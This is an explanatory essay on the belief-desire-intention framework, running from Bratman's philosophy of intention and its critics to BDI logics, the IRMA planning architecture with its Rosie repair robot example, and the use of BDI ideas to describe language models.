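# The Belief-Desire-Intention Framework: From Bratman's Theory of Intention to Models of Language Generation

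## Belief, desire and intention: the three states and the notation

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework describes an agent by three kinds of state: what it takes the world to be like (belief), what it wants (desire), and what it has committed itself to doing (intention). An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings with some end in view, whether a person, a robot or a computer program. The central idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in papers of the early 1980s and then in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treated intentions as parts of plans that people adopt before filling in the details. From the mid-1980s, computer scientists used this idea to develop program designs, logics and working systems. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, lists a fault-diagnosis system for the space shuttle among the results.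 *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a probabilistic version of the framework to describe how people come to write what they write, and what a program trained on their writing could learn from it.

A simple example shows the three states. Ruth wants to hear a lecture that starts at noon on the other side of town. She thinks the bus is probably running, although the drivers have threatened to strike. Over breakfast, she decides to take the 11.20 bus.

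She believes that the bus is probably running. Her belief can be false, and she doesn't have to be sure of it. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, distinguish "belief" from "knowledge" because a system's beliefs only have to give information about the likely state of its environment, and some of the assumptions behind them may fail.

Her desire is to hear the lecture. She may have other desires that conflict with it, such as having lunch with her sister at noon, and there is nothing wrong with wanting both. In the stricter usage of artificial intelligence, a goal is a desire that an agent has chosen to pursue. An agent's goals must be compatible with each other, and the agent must believe it can achieve them. Not everyone follows this usage; Georgeff, for example, uses "goal" and "desire" almost interchangeably and admits that this is loose.

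She intends to take the 11.20. She has stopped comparing the bus with the bicycle and started thinking about when to leave the house.

Beliefs and intentions differ in what should change when they do not match the world. If Ruth learns that the drivers have walked out, she should change her belief. If she notices at ten o'clock that she is not yet on a bus, she has a reason to act on her intention, not to give it up. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, compare intentions to an architect's blueprints, in contrast to sketches of a building that already stands.

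The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three forms that intention takes. For example, at breakfast Ruth intends to take the bus, which is an intention for the future. At ten past eleven she walks down the hill with the intention of catching it. She then boards it intentionally, rather than being pushed on by the crowd. How these three forms are related is a large question in the philosophy of action. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, recommends starting with intentions for the future, which are what BDI researchers usually mean by "intention".

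### Practical reasoning and the older belief-desire account

At breakfast, Ruth uses theoretical reasoning, which adds to or changes her beliefs, to work out whether the bus is running, and practical reasoning to decide what to do about the lecture. In slides for a course on software agents, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) follow Bratman in defining practical reasoning as "weighing conflicting considerations for and against competing options", where the considerations come from what the agent wants and believes.

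Philosophers disagree about where this kind of reasoning ends. On the narrowest view that Wallace and Kiesewetter describe, it ends in a belief about what one ought to do, and forming the intention is a further step outside the reasoning. Others hold that it ends in the intention, and a third group holds that it can end directly in action. BDI researchers generally treat the intention as the output. On any of these views, Ruth may conclude that she should go and still be reading a novel at noon, a failure called akrasia, or weakness of will.

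The course slides divide practical reasoning into deliberation, which settles what to bring about, and means-end reasoning, which then works out how. *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, an article in the journal *Informal Logic*, traces means-end reasoning to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The reasoner starts with a wish for some end, asks what would bring it about, and asks the same of each answer until they reach something they can do directly. For example, Ruth can hear the lecture if she is in the hall by noon. She can be there by noon if she gets off at the university by ten to twelve, and she can do that if she boards the 11.20. To board the 11.20 she has to leave the house at ten past eleven, which she can do directly.

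This chain contains a wish and some beliefs about means. Many philosophers thought that nothing more was needed to explain action, a position called the belief-desire account (Bratman writes "desire-belief model"). Its best-known source is a 1963 essay by Donald Davidson. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, an action counts as intentional because of its relation to a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain sort and a belief that this action is of that sort. Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* gives the example of refuelling a mower. Your reason to do so is your desire to mow the lawn together with your belief about what you must do to mow it, and the reason is complete without a third state.

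The account has two versions, which differ over whether intention is a state of mind. For the early Davidson, talk of the intention with which someone acts did not refer to a state of mind but redescribed the action in light of its primary reason. Robert Audi, Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland, whom Bratman lists as explicit defenders of reduction, held that intending is a state consisting of certain desires and beliefs. On Audi's version, as Mintoff reports it, someone who adopts an intention to mow the lawn comes to want to mow it more than to do anything else. Ruth's intention to take the 11.20 would then consist of wanting to take it more than to do anything else, together with the beliefs that go with that desire.

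Davidson came to think that his first account had trouble with intentions that a person has not yet begun to act on, such as an intention to review a book one has not opened. Bratman went further and argued that intentions are a distinct kind of state that cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. The encyclopedia lists Michael Ridge (1998) and Neil Sinhababu (2013) among those who have since returned to the reductive programme.

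### The notation

Andreas gives a compact set of symbols for the three states, and Ruth's morning supplies the values.

The world is in one of a set of states, *S*. For her purposes three will do: the 11.20 is on time, it is late, or it is not running. Her belief, *B*, is a probability distribution over *S*, which means that each state gets a number between 0 and 1 and the numbers add up to 1. Suppose they are these:

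- *B*(on time) = 0.80
- *B*(late) = 0.15
- *B*(not running) = 0.05

"The bus is probably running" is the everyday report of this distribution, since the first two numbers add up to 0.95.

Her desire, *D*, is about what may happen later. Andreas describes it as "a weighting or ordering over possible future states". An ordering only ranks the futures, with hearing the whole lecture first, hearing the last half second and hearing none of it third. A weighting gives each future a number, say 10, 4 and 0, so it can also show that missing the first half would be a bigger loss to Ruth (6) than then missing the rest (4).

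Her intention, *I*, is a plan to leave at 11.10, board the 11.20 and get off at the university. She has not decided where she will sit or how she will get home, and she does not need to yet. A plan that leaves some times or means undecided is a partial plan.

The symbols also fit into a cycle. *B* and *D* lead the agent to form *I*, and *I* gives rise to actions, *A*. The actions change the world and bring new observations, which change *B*. Suppose Ruth checks her phone on the way out and reads that the strike is off. If that rules out "not running" and tells her nothing else, she drops the 0.05 and divides the other two probabilities by 0.95. *B* is now about 0.84 for "on time" and 0.16 for "late". *D* stays the same, because news about buses doesn't affect how much she wants to hear the lecture.

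Andreas uses much the same contrast to define belief and desire in a system whose parts are unlabeled. A belief is a component of the system's state that has high mutual information with the system's past observations, so knowing one tells you a lot about the other. A desire is a component that is independent of those observations but has high mutual information with the system's actions.

This notation is a later addition to Bratman's theory. Andreas credits the framework to Bratman's book, but Bratman wrote about people who make plans, in prose and without this mathematics. The closest he comes to it in *Two Faces of Intention* is a footnote on the word "plan". He remarks there that a plan is sometimes an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, which is a rule that gives an output for some inputs and none for others. Ruth's would pair "the 11.20 pulls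 in" with "board it" and have no entry for "the 11.20 never comes". At other times "plan" means the state of mind of having a plan, and Bratman adopts this second sense. The *I* in the notation is closer to the abstract structure, since two people can share it when only one of them is committed to carrying it out.

The notation also leaves open whether intention is a separate state. *I* can be shorthand for whatever *B* and *D* jointly favour, as in the belief-desire account, or it can stand for a further state with its own persistence, as in Bratman's. The symbols don't specify how an agent should get from *B* and *D* to a choice either, so Rao and Georgeff use probabilities and payoffs from decision theory.

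### Three things called "BDI"

People use the abbreviation BDI for a philosophical theory, a family of logics and a kind of software. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) sort the literature along these lines in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*. The philosophical theory is Bratman's account of human beings as planners.

The logics are formal languages for stating what an agent believes, wants and intends, and for deriving what follows from those statements. Rao and Georgeff developed the most influential of them. It uses possible worlds, each of which is one complete way things could be. In their version, a world is a branching tree with a fork wherever the agent has a choice. An agent believes something if it holds in every world the agent regards as possible. If there is a noon lecture in every such world, Ruth believes that there is one. She does not believe outright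 that the bus is running, because she regards a few worlds as possible in which it is not. The logic therefore gives a yes or a no where the distribution *B* gives 0.95. Rao and Georgeff make this simplification knowingly, for cases in which nobody has good estimates of the probabilities.

In BDI software, the main data structures are named after belief, desire and intention. Georgeff acknowledges that these names need not stand for much inside a computer, and he defends them on practical grounds. He argues that conventional programs keep no record of why they are executing a task, so they cannot recover from a failed step unless a programmer foresaw the failure. A person who misses a train, by contrast, can find another way to her destination because she knows where she is and remembers where she was going.

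| State | In Bratman's theory | In Rao and Georgeff's logic | In software, according to Georgeff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | what a person takes to be so | the worlds the agent believes possible | a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions |
| Desire | what a person wants, conflicts allowed | the worlds the agent desires to bring about | a variable, a record or a logical expression standing for an end state |
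| Intention | a commitment that forms part of a plan | the worlds the agent intends to bring about | a set of running processes that the system can interrupt |

The versions of BDI in the table are linked more loosely than the user guide to Jadex, a toolkit for building BDI programs, suggests. The guide presents them roughly as one theory at three levels of detail: Bratman proposed a philosophical model, and Rao and Georgeff turned it into a formal theory and a way of running software agents. In the panel discussion that Georgeff and colleagues published, the computer scientist Martha Pollack points out that one can find the three concepts useful for building agents and still reject Bratman's claim that intentions focus an agent's further reasoning. She adds that the Procedural Reasoning System, the best-known environment for writing BDI programs, does not require developers to follow that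 claim. The application's designer decides how its beliefs, desires and intentions affect one another. The label "BDI" on a program is therefore weak evidence that the program works as Bratman thought people do.

Andreas's use of the framework fits none of these categories, because he offers a simplified statistical account of where text comes from rather than a logic or a program with three labelled stores.

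### Language models, probes and interventions

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) after a given text. Andreas writes this as *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁), where *x*ᵢ is the next token and the tokens after the bar are the text so far. After "Ruth ran down the hill to catch the", a good model gives "bus" a high probability and "lecture" a low one. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Most current models are neural networks, which compute the probabilities using long lists of intermediate numbers called activations.

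Researchers who want to know whether such a network represents anything like a belief or an intention have to look in its activations, because no part of the network is labelled as storing either. They can do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations. For example, they could record the activations produced by many passages about people going to lectures, then train a probe to tell whether the person in each passage thinks the bus is running. If the probe succeeds on new passages, the activations contain that information.

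The model might still not use it. A researcher can test this with an intervention, in which she changes an activation and checks whether the model's output changes as predicted. In the bus case, she would shift the activations towards the pattern for "thinks the bus is not running" and see whether the model now continues the story with a taxi.

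## Bratman's theory: intentions as partial plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people usually form intentions in advance, as Ruth did at breakfast, instead of waiting until it is time to act. Deliberation takes time and attention, and people are often short of both when they have to act, so they do some of it beforehand. They also need to coordinate their activities with other people's and with their own later ones. Once Ruth has settled on the 11.20, a friend can save her a seat and she can promise to ring her sister from the bus.

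Bratman's example of a partial plan is to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. He can decide later how to get from his hotel to the airport, and meanwhile his spouse can plan to meet him when he arrives.

Not every agent plans. In *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994), Bratman allows that a cat may act purposively on beliefs and desires alone. His argument that intention is a separate state therefore rests on what planning agents do, and gives no reason to think that everything with goals has intentions.

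### What desire cannot do

A desire is one consideration in a decision, whereas an intention settles it. Ruth's wish to have lunch with her sister counts against going to the lecture, but she can give it due weight and still go. Once she intends to go, she will normally leave the house when the time comes without asking again whether she should. In his 1987 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman calls intentions "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", where a pro-attitude is any state of favouring something.

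Ruth might want the lecture more than the lunch, and know that she does, while still treating the question as open. This is a difficulty for someone who reduces intention to desire and argues that the strongest desire also controls conduct. The difference between intention and desire is clearer when two options are equally attractive. Suppose a second bus leaves at 11.22 and would suit Ruth just as well. Her desires and beliefs favour neither bus, yet she can pick the 11.20, tell her friend to look out for it and forget the other. Bratman counts this ability to settle on one of several equally attractive options as part of planning.

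Ties are also a problem for Davidson's later proposal that intending an action is judging it desirable without qualification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman argues that if the judgement ranks the action above every alternative, nobody could choose between equally desirable options. He also argues that if it only ranks the action no lower than the alternatives, a person could intend two options that she knows are incompatible.

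Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that desire-belief pairs can account for the facts about intention that Bratman relies on. In the case of the two buses, a reductionist could hold that picking the 11.20 gives Ruth a new and stronger desire to take it. But that desire would have to last without any new reason behind it, rule out the 11.22 and prompt her to think about when to leave, so it is hard to see how it would differ from an intention except in name. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman says that his own argument against the reduction is only indirect. He describes a theory of intention without the reduction and takes that theory's plausibility as evidence against the reduction.

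### Consistency and means-end coherence

Plans help with coordination only if they meet certain standards, which Bratman treats as norms of rationality. One is consistency, which he divides into weak and strong forms. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all belong to one plan that does not contradict itself, and strongly consistent if that whole plan could succeed while the person's beliefs are true.

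Bratman gives the example of a day on which he wants to play basketball and also wants to finish a paper, but knows he can't do both. Having both desires is not irrational, just as it isn't for Ruth to want both the lecture and the lunch. If he intended to do both, his plan would be consistent in itself, since some people manage both in one day, but it could not succeed if his beliefs are true. Other things equal, this would make him irrational, because nobody can organise a day around a plan they believe must fail.

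Strong consistency allows an agent to doubt that he will do what he intends. Bratman might plan to stop at a bookstore on the way home while knowing that he tends to forget such things once he is on his bicycle. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, so the intention is consistent with his beliefs. H. P. Grice and Gilbert Harman held the stronger view that anyone who intends to do something believes that they will do it.

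A compromise would be to require that a person who intends to do something believe she is more likely than not to succeed. Bratman rejects this because such intentions could not always be combined into larger plans, and combining them is much of the point of having them. Suppose a woman gives a probability of 0.6 to stopping at the bookstore and 0.6 to finishing a paper tonight, and the two are independent. The probability that she does both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so she could rationally intend each but not both together.

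A partial plan can leave out means, but means-end coherence requires the planner to have filled them in as far as she believes is necessary at the time. On Friday, Bratman can intend to fly on Sunday evening with no idea how he will reach the airport, but by late Sunday afternoon he must have worked that out.

Not every necessary step needs its own intention. In another of Bratman's examples, a skilled basketball player intends to shoot a jump shot and knows that this involves stopping on his left foot. He need not intend to stop on that foot, because he plans at the level of the whole shot. This fits the version of the norm that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the 1987 book, under which a person who intends an end must also intend a means if she believes that *intending* it is necessary. The player believes that he must stop on his left foot, but not that he must intend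 to.

### Stability

The third norm concerns how long intentions should last. Bratman imagines that he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert. If he learns that he can't get to the theatre, he has to reconsider, because he can't rationally intend what he believes to be impossible. If he learns something that makes the play more attractive, he doesn't need to. The harder cases lie in between, such as finding on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, or hearing on the way about a string quartet.

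Davidson had compared an intention for the future to "an interim report", based on one's present view of the situation and without authority if that view turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies that this overlooks the time and effort that reconsidering takes. Suppose he plans to see the play but would get five dollars' worth more enjoyment from the quartet. Working out whether to switch, including finding a new route and rearranging supper, would take eight dollars' worth of time and trouble. It is therefore reasonable for him to go to the play without comparing the two again, even though a new comparison would favour the quartet.

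Nobody can work out whether to reconsider a plan every time they learn something new, because working it out takes time. People mostly reconsider, or don't, out of habit. Bratman therefore assesses these habits, and counts one as reasonable if it serves a person's rational desires well enough in the long run. A habit's effects on coordination also matter. If a friend knows you rarely cancel lunch, she will go further out of her way to keep the appointment. Someone writing a book can make sacrifices for it early on if she trusts herself not to drop it at the first excuse.

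This account faces an objection like the one J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if it follows a rule with good consequences. If the rule exists for its good consequences, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it would plainly have better consequences. Smart called following it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman avoids a similar worship of habits by limiting where the habits apply. He holds that someone must reconsider when it is obvious to her that changing course would be worth the effort and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement.

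A puzzle by Gregory Kavka shows a drawback of this limit. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you sick but won't kill you. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this in advance. Edward McClennen recommends a policy of carrying out such plans anyway, because someone with that policy can form the intention and get the money. Bratman disagrees, because in the afternoon it will be obvious that drinking is silly. A person who reasons as he recommends therefore can't form the intention or collect the million.

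He suspects that designers of artificial planners may be able to build in whatever strategy of reconsideration works best over the long run, because they only have to justify the strategy, whereas a reflective person also has to justify each act.

### Three roles in reasoning and action

The flight home also shows how an intention guides further reasoning. Because Bratman intends to fly home, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, and this problem determines which options are relevant. The intention and his other plans together filter those options. He plans to see an old friend in the afternoon, so he rules out the afternoon limousine without weighing its merits. He then uses his ordinary desires and beliefs to choose between a cab and a bus after the meeting, weighing speed and convenience against cost. Bratman says intentions provide "framework reasons", which affect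 what a person considers rather than adding weight to one option.

Finally, intentions guide action and lead agents to track whether they succeed. If Bratman plans to take a cab at six and misses the first one, he tries to get another. Ruth would likewise look for another way across town if the 11.20 drove past her stop.

These roles can also be used to test what someone intends. If an agent expects an outcome but does not look for ways to bring it about, rule out options that would prevent it, or check whether it is happening, that is evidence that she does not intend it.

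### The video games

Bratman argues against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that people intend to do whatever they do intentionally. His argument uses a series of video games. In the first, a player guides a missile towards a target. He is skilled, but the game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed. If he hits the target through skill, in the way he was trying to, he hits it intentionally. The Simple View implies that he intended to hit it, which is acceptable, since a person can intend to do something while doubting that they will succeed.

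Next, the player is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. It still seems acceptable that he intended to hit each target.

In the last case, he knows that both machines will shut down if both missiles are about to strike, so he can hit either target but not both. There is a reward for hitting either one. He plays both games anyway, because this improves his chances, and he hits target 1. The argument then runs as follows:

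1. If someone does a thing intentionally, he intends to do it (the Simple View).
2. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
3. His attitudes to the two targets are alike, so if he intends to hit target 1, he also intends to hit target 2.
4. If he intends to hit each target while knowing that he can't hit both, he is irrational.
5. He is not irrational.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that he intends to hit each target. Premise 4 then implies that he is irrational, which contradicts premise 5. At least one premise must be false, and Bratman rejects the Simple View.

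A defender of that view could question premise 2 and claim that the player only hits *one of the targets* intentionally. That would be plausible for someone firing a single gun at two targets close together. But Bratman points out that his player steers each missile by watching its target, and stops trying for target 1 because he sees that he has hit that very target.

Premise 4 is easier to dispute. One objection is that consistency matters only for intentions about the future. Bratman answers that the player may have planned the games that morning as part of his day, and that nobody exempts beliefs about the present from consistency. Another objection is that the reward gives the player a good reason to be inconsistent. Bratman replies that the player need only *try* to hit each target to pursue the reward, and he can do that without intending to hit it.

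Much of the argument depends on that reply, and not everyone accepts that a person can try to hit a target without intending to hit it. Bratman can appeal to the filtering role of intentions. Someone who intended to hit target 1 would have to give up any plan to hit target 2, and the player sees no need to. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected in 1991 that this multiplies states that resemble intention. The player moves his hand "with the intention of" hitting target 1, and Bratman has to explain that phrase by a weaker state, which he calls a guiding desire. The encyclopedia also describes an alternative that keeps the Simple View and allows good reasons to outweigh the demand for consistency. Other philosophers say that the player partially intends to hit each target.

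The video game argument assumes a strict form of the consistency norm, so it can't establish that norm. It does show that keeping both the norm and the Simple View has unwelcome consequences. Bratman also has to explain why people who notice that their intentions conflict usually revise them, while the player calmly carries on.

Bratman still thinks that an intentional action generally involves an intention to do something. The player may intend to try to hit target 1 and to try to hit target 2. Hitting target 1 is then in the "motivational potential" of his intention, meaning that he could hit it intentionally in carrying out that intention. Bratman sketches one set of sufficient conditions for hitting the target intentionally: the player wants to hit it and for that reason intends to try, he hits it while carrying out that intention and in the way he was trying to, and his success depends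 in an appropriate way on his skill.

Some actions may not involve even this much. If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball and you catch it, it seems a stretch to say you had a plan. Bratman left the case open in 1984, and ten years later suggested that such a catch might be voluntary and goal-directed without being intentional. Critics see a deeper problem here, since a theory of intentions as plans may not explain why intentional action should involve intention at all. Levy (2021), in *Disjunctivism about Intending*, gives up the plan-like state altogether. On his account, someone who acts with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or making some kind of failed attempt at it, and the two cases share no state of intention.

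### The two bombers

The other well-known case concerns side effects. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes it at length from the 1987 book. Two pilots want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the raid will kill the children in the school next to it, but after much worry he has concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. Bratman holds that Terror Bomber intends to kill the children, while Strategic Bomber only expects to.

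The three roles make this claim more concrete. If both pilots learn the night before that the school will be empty, Terror Bomber has to find another time or target, but Strategic Bomber can fly as planned. If someone proposes a warning siren that would clear the school without affecting the plant, Terror Bomber has to rule it out, while Strategic Bomber can welcome it. Over the target, Terror Bomber will check whether he has hit the school and turn back if he has missed, while Strategic Bomber will check the plant.

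Bratman assumes that anyone who intends an outcome will normally be disposed to pursue it in these ways. He supports this assumption with the example of a man who runs a marathon in heirloom sneakers, knowing that he will wear them down. The man intends to be at the track by nine and thinks about how to get there, but he does not think about how to wear down his sneakers, and he does not pace himself by their condition. The argument also depends on Strategic Bomber lacking these dispositions. If he would go back to bomb the school after missing it, its destruction would no longer count as a side effect.

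Bratman accepts that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally. He thinks people call actions intentional partly to hold one another responsible, and a pilot is responsible for deaths he knowingly causes. But what the pilot intends depends on how he reasons and acts, so he can kill the children intentionally without intending to kill them. This gives Bratman a second case against the Simple View, one that does not rely on the consistency norm. A defender of the view would have to say that Strategic Bomber kills the children knowingly but not intentionally.

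Many writers have used the bombers to argue about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. In the longer extract in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman says that his main interest is the psychology, and that one can accept the distinction without giving it this moral weight. Hills (2007) does use Bratman's conception of intention to support the doctrine, in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

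Di Nucci argues that the story leaves too much open to support it. Bratman himself remarks that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option, so the difference in intention need not reflect a difference in what the two men are willing to do. The story also doesn't specify what each pilot believes would weaken the enemy. Each may or may not believe that killing children would, and may or may not believe that destroying munitions would, which makes sixteen combinations for the two pilots. Di Nucci sets aside the twelve in which at least one pilot doesn't believe in his own method. The pilots have the same beliefs in only one of the remaining four, where both think that either method would work.

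Di Nucci asks how two pilots with the same goal and the same beliefs could differ in intention. On Bratman's theory they can, because planners can settle on either of two options that their desires and beliefs support equally. This supports the psychological claim more than the moral one. If Terror Bomber could have aimed at the plant but chose the school, people may condemn him for that choice, and the doctrine of double effect is not needed to explain why. Di Nucci also reports that he tested for the supposed moral intuition experimentally and found no evidence of it.

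### Why the norms bind

In 1987 Bratman rejected a simple explanation of why inconsistent or incoherent plans are irrational and not merely inconvenient, namely that intending to do something gives a person an extra reason to do it. One of his objections was that a person could then make a worse choice the better one just by deciding on it, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Suppose that Ruth's reasons for cycling have a weight of 10 and her reasons for taking the bus a weight of 9, and she irrationally decides on the bus. If her decision adds 2, her reasons for the bus now outweigh her reasons for cycling by 11 to 10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman also objected that an extra reason is only one consideration among many, whereas means-end coherence is a strict demand.

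Bratman himself gave the pragmatic answer that people who keep their plans consistent, coherent and fairly stable do better in the long run at getting what they rationally want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma here. If the benefits of the general practice give people a reason to comply in each case, the bootstrapping problem returns. If they do not, people may have good reason to adopt a pattern of reasoning that is irrational in a particular case.

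Cognitivists try to derive the norms of intention from the norms of belief. J. David Velleman held that intentions are beliefs that bring about their own fulfilment, and that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning. Kieran Setiya and others defend a more modest version, on which intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. The requirement of consistency then follows directly. If Ruth intends to be at the lecture at noon and at her sister's at noon, she believes that she will be in two places at once. Means-end coherence follows in a similar way. If she intends to hear the lecture, she believes that she will. If she also believes that she must leave at 11.10 to hear it, but neither intends nor expects to leave then, she has failed to draw an obvious conclusion from her beliefs.

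Cognitivism also explains why it sounds odd to say "I intend to go, but I may not go". But the forgetful cyclist seems to intend to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will. Some cognitivists reply that he only intends to try, although a man who expects to forget may not even believe that he will try. Setiya suggests that forming an intention to do something makes a person more confident that he will do it. This accounts for the cyclist but weakens the derivation, because modest confidence in each of two incompatible outcomes is not inconsistent. The video-game player could, without error, assign a probability of 0.3 to hitting each target and 0 to hitting both.

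Bratman has raised a different problem for the derivation of means-end coherence. Ruth could repair her beliefs without forming an intention, simply by predicting that she will leave at 11.10 because her sister always pushes her out of the door by then. Cognitivists would still have to explain why she should *intend* to leave.

Side effects are also a problem for cognitivists, since Strategic Bomber believes that he will kill the children just as firmly as Terror Bomber does. Bratman doubts that Velleman's theory can separate what people intend from what they foresee. The theory also says that people have a general tendency to fulfil their own expectations, and Bratman objects that this would motivate someone who expects to trip over a step to trip over it. Cognitivists can reply that an intention is a belief with a special role in guiding action, but they then need to explain that role,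 which is the problem Bratman began with.

Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny think the search for a source is a mistake. In their view, there are no separate norms of consistency and coherence for intentions, only reasons for and against particular actions, and Bratman's requirements are a "myth". If Ruth plans to be in two places at noon, she will waste a bus fare or let someone down, and those are reasons enough to change her plans. This view avoids bootstrapping altogether, but it has more trouble explaining ties. If the lecture and the lunch are equally worth attending, she has good reason for each intention taken alone, and the fault seems to lie in holding both.

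Bratman later keeps the norms but changes their form and how he defends them. Following John Broome, he reads each norm as forbidding a combination of attitudes. Ruth must not at the same time intend to hear the lecture, believe that this requires her to intend to leave at 11.10, and fail to intend to leave then. She can comply by intending to leave or by giving up the lecture, so intending a foolish end does not create a reason to take the means to it. A difficulty remains for someone who cannot give up her end, because she can comply only by adopting the means.

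In reply, Bratman now argues that consistency and coherence are part of the practical commitment that planning involves, and that they make self-governance possible. Someone who has settled on being at both the lecture and lunch has not really settled what to do with her day, so she is not fully directing it. On this view, self-governance is valuable in itself, which gives the norms a basis beyond the long-run usefulness of planning. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018) extends the discussion to how intentions should persist over time, including when people are tempted to abandon them. Setiya, John Brunero, Jonathan Way and others still dispute whether this defence escapes the dilemma.

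## A repair robot that must limit its own deliberation

Designers of artificial planners can ask whether a machine that follows the norms of planning does its job better than one that doesn't, without settling why those norms bind human beings. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argued in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that it would, because a machine that has adopted plans has fewer options to compare. The paper describes the parts of an agent that handle practical reasoning and how they fit together, but it does not give a program. The design later became known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture).

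### Deliberation takes time

At the time, artificial intelligence and decision theory each dealt with half of practical reasoning. AI researchers wrote planning programs that did means-end reasoning, searching for a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal. Decision theorists studied how to choose among competing options, but assumed the options were already known. A robot has to do both in limited time.

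Bratman and colleagues call such an agent "resource bounded". No person or robot can complete arbitrarily large computations in a fixed time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that a change will undermine its starting assumptions. If Ruth spent all morning comparing the bus with the bicycle, she would miss the 11.20. Planning programs of the period typically finished a plan before carrying it out, on the assumption that the world would stay the same in the meantime. Some could replan when a step failed, but they relied on the same assumption while doing so.

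### From option to intention

The architecture has separate stores for beliefs, desires, adopted plans and a plan library. The plan library contains recipes, which are beliefs about what actions would achieve what effects under what conditions. An agent may know how to borrow a book and how to buy one without intending to do either. If she decides to read a certain book today, she has adopted a partial plan, which either recipe could complete.

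If an agent plans to read a book but has not planned how to get it, the means-end reasoner proposes buying or borrowing it. This component can run at any time, but it must run when the plan is about to become means-end incoherent, for example because the shops will soon close. The opportunity analyser responds to changes in the agent's surroundings by proposing options unrelated to any existing plan, such as listening when she passes a free concert or jumping aside when she sees a car coming towards her.

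Each option then goes to a compatibility filter, which checks it against the agent's plans and beliefs. If she plans to spend all her cash on lunch, the filter blocks buying the book with cash, but the less specific option of buying the book passes because she could pay by card. Leaving the method of payment open therefore keeps an option that a more detailed plan might have excluded. The options that pass go to the deliberation process, which weighs any that compete and produces an intention that becomes part of her plans.

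The filter saves effort only if it needs much less computation than deliberation does. The paper suggests comparing only times and places, and blocking any option that would overlap with something the agent already intends. Known algorithms can check many such overlaps quickly. A filter that uses little computation may make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" if it lets through some incompatible options and "clogged" if it blocks some compatible ones, but they think it could still be useful.

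Some incompatible options are still worth considering, so a filter override runs alongside the filter. It contains a set of conditions, such as "this would save an expensive part". If a blocked option meets one of these conditions, the deliberation process compares it with the intended action it conflicts with, and the agent may still keep the original intention. Otherwise, the agent does not deliberate about the option.

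If an agent has to abandon a plan that was a means to something else she intends, the larger plan has a gap, and the means-end reasoner searches for another way to fill it. If the abandoned plan wasn't a means to anything else, the desire behind it may remain and lead to new deliberation when an opportunity comes up.

### Rosie and the screen tube

The paper illustrates the override with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Her first task is to fix a terminal whose video display has stopped working. She believes cathode-ray tubes often burn out and assumes this one has, so she decides to replace it and takes a new tube with her.

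In one scenario, the robot finds that the tube is fine and the contrast is turned right down. Turning it up is incompatible with her intention to fix the display by replacing the tube, so the filter blocks this option. But the option also triggers the override, so she reconsiders. Turning a knob is so much cheaper than fitting a new tube that the saving easily justifies the time she spends deliberating.

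In another case, the old tube has failed but she could repair it. She works through the complicated pros and cons of repair and decides in favour of it. Repair is slightly better, but she would have done better overall to replace the tube without deliberating and go on to her next job. In a variant, the old tube is so worn that it would soon break again if repaired. She deliberates and decides to replace it after all, so deliberating has gained her nothing.

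In the remaining scenarios, she finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind next to the terminal. The override is not triggered, and she fits the tube she brought. If her own tube is better, she has avoided a pointless comparison. If the spare is slightly better and the two would have been easy to compare, she has missed a small gain. If the spare is slightly better but the comparison would have kept her from important work, she was right to carry on.

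The paper gives no figures for these cases, so the ones below are invented. All gains and losses are in minutes of Rosie's time. The last column compares the outcome of her choice about whether to reconsider with the outcome of the opposite choice.

| Situation | What Rosie finds | Reconsiders? | Gain from a change of plan | Cost of deliberating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | contrast turned down | yes | 60 | 5 | 55 better |
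| 1b | repairable tube | yes | 5 | 15 | 10 worse |
| 2 | repairable but worn tube | yes | 0 | 15 | 15 worse |
| 3 | inferior spare | no | 0 | 10 | 10 better |
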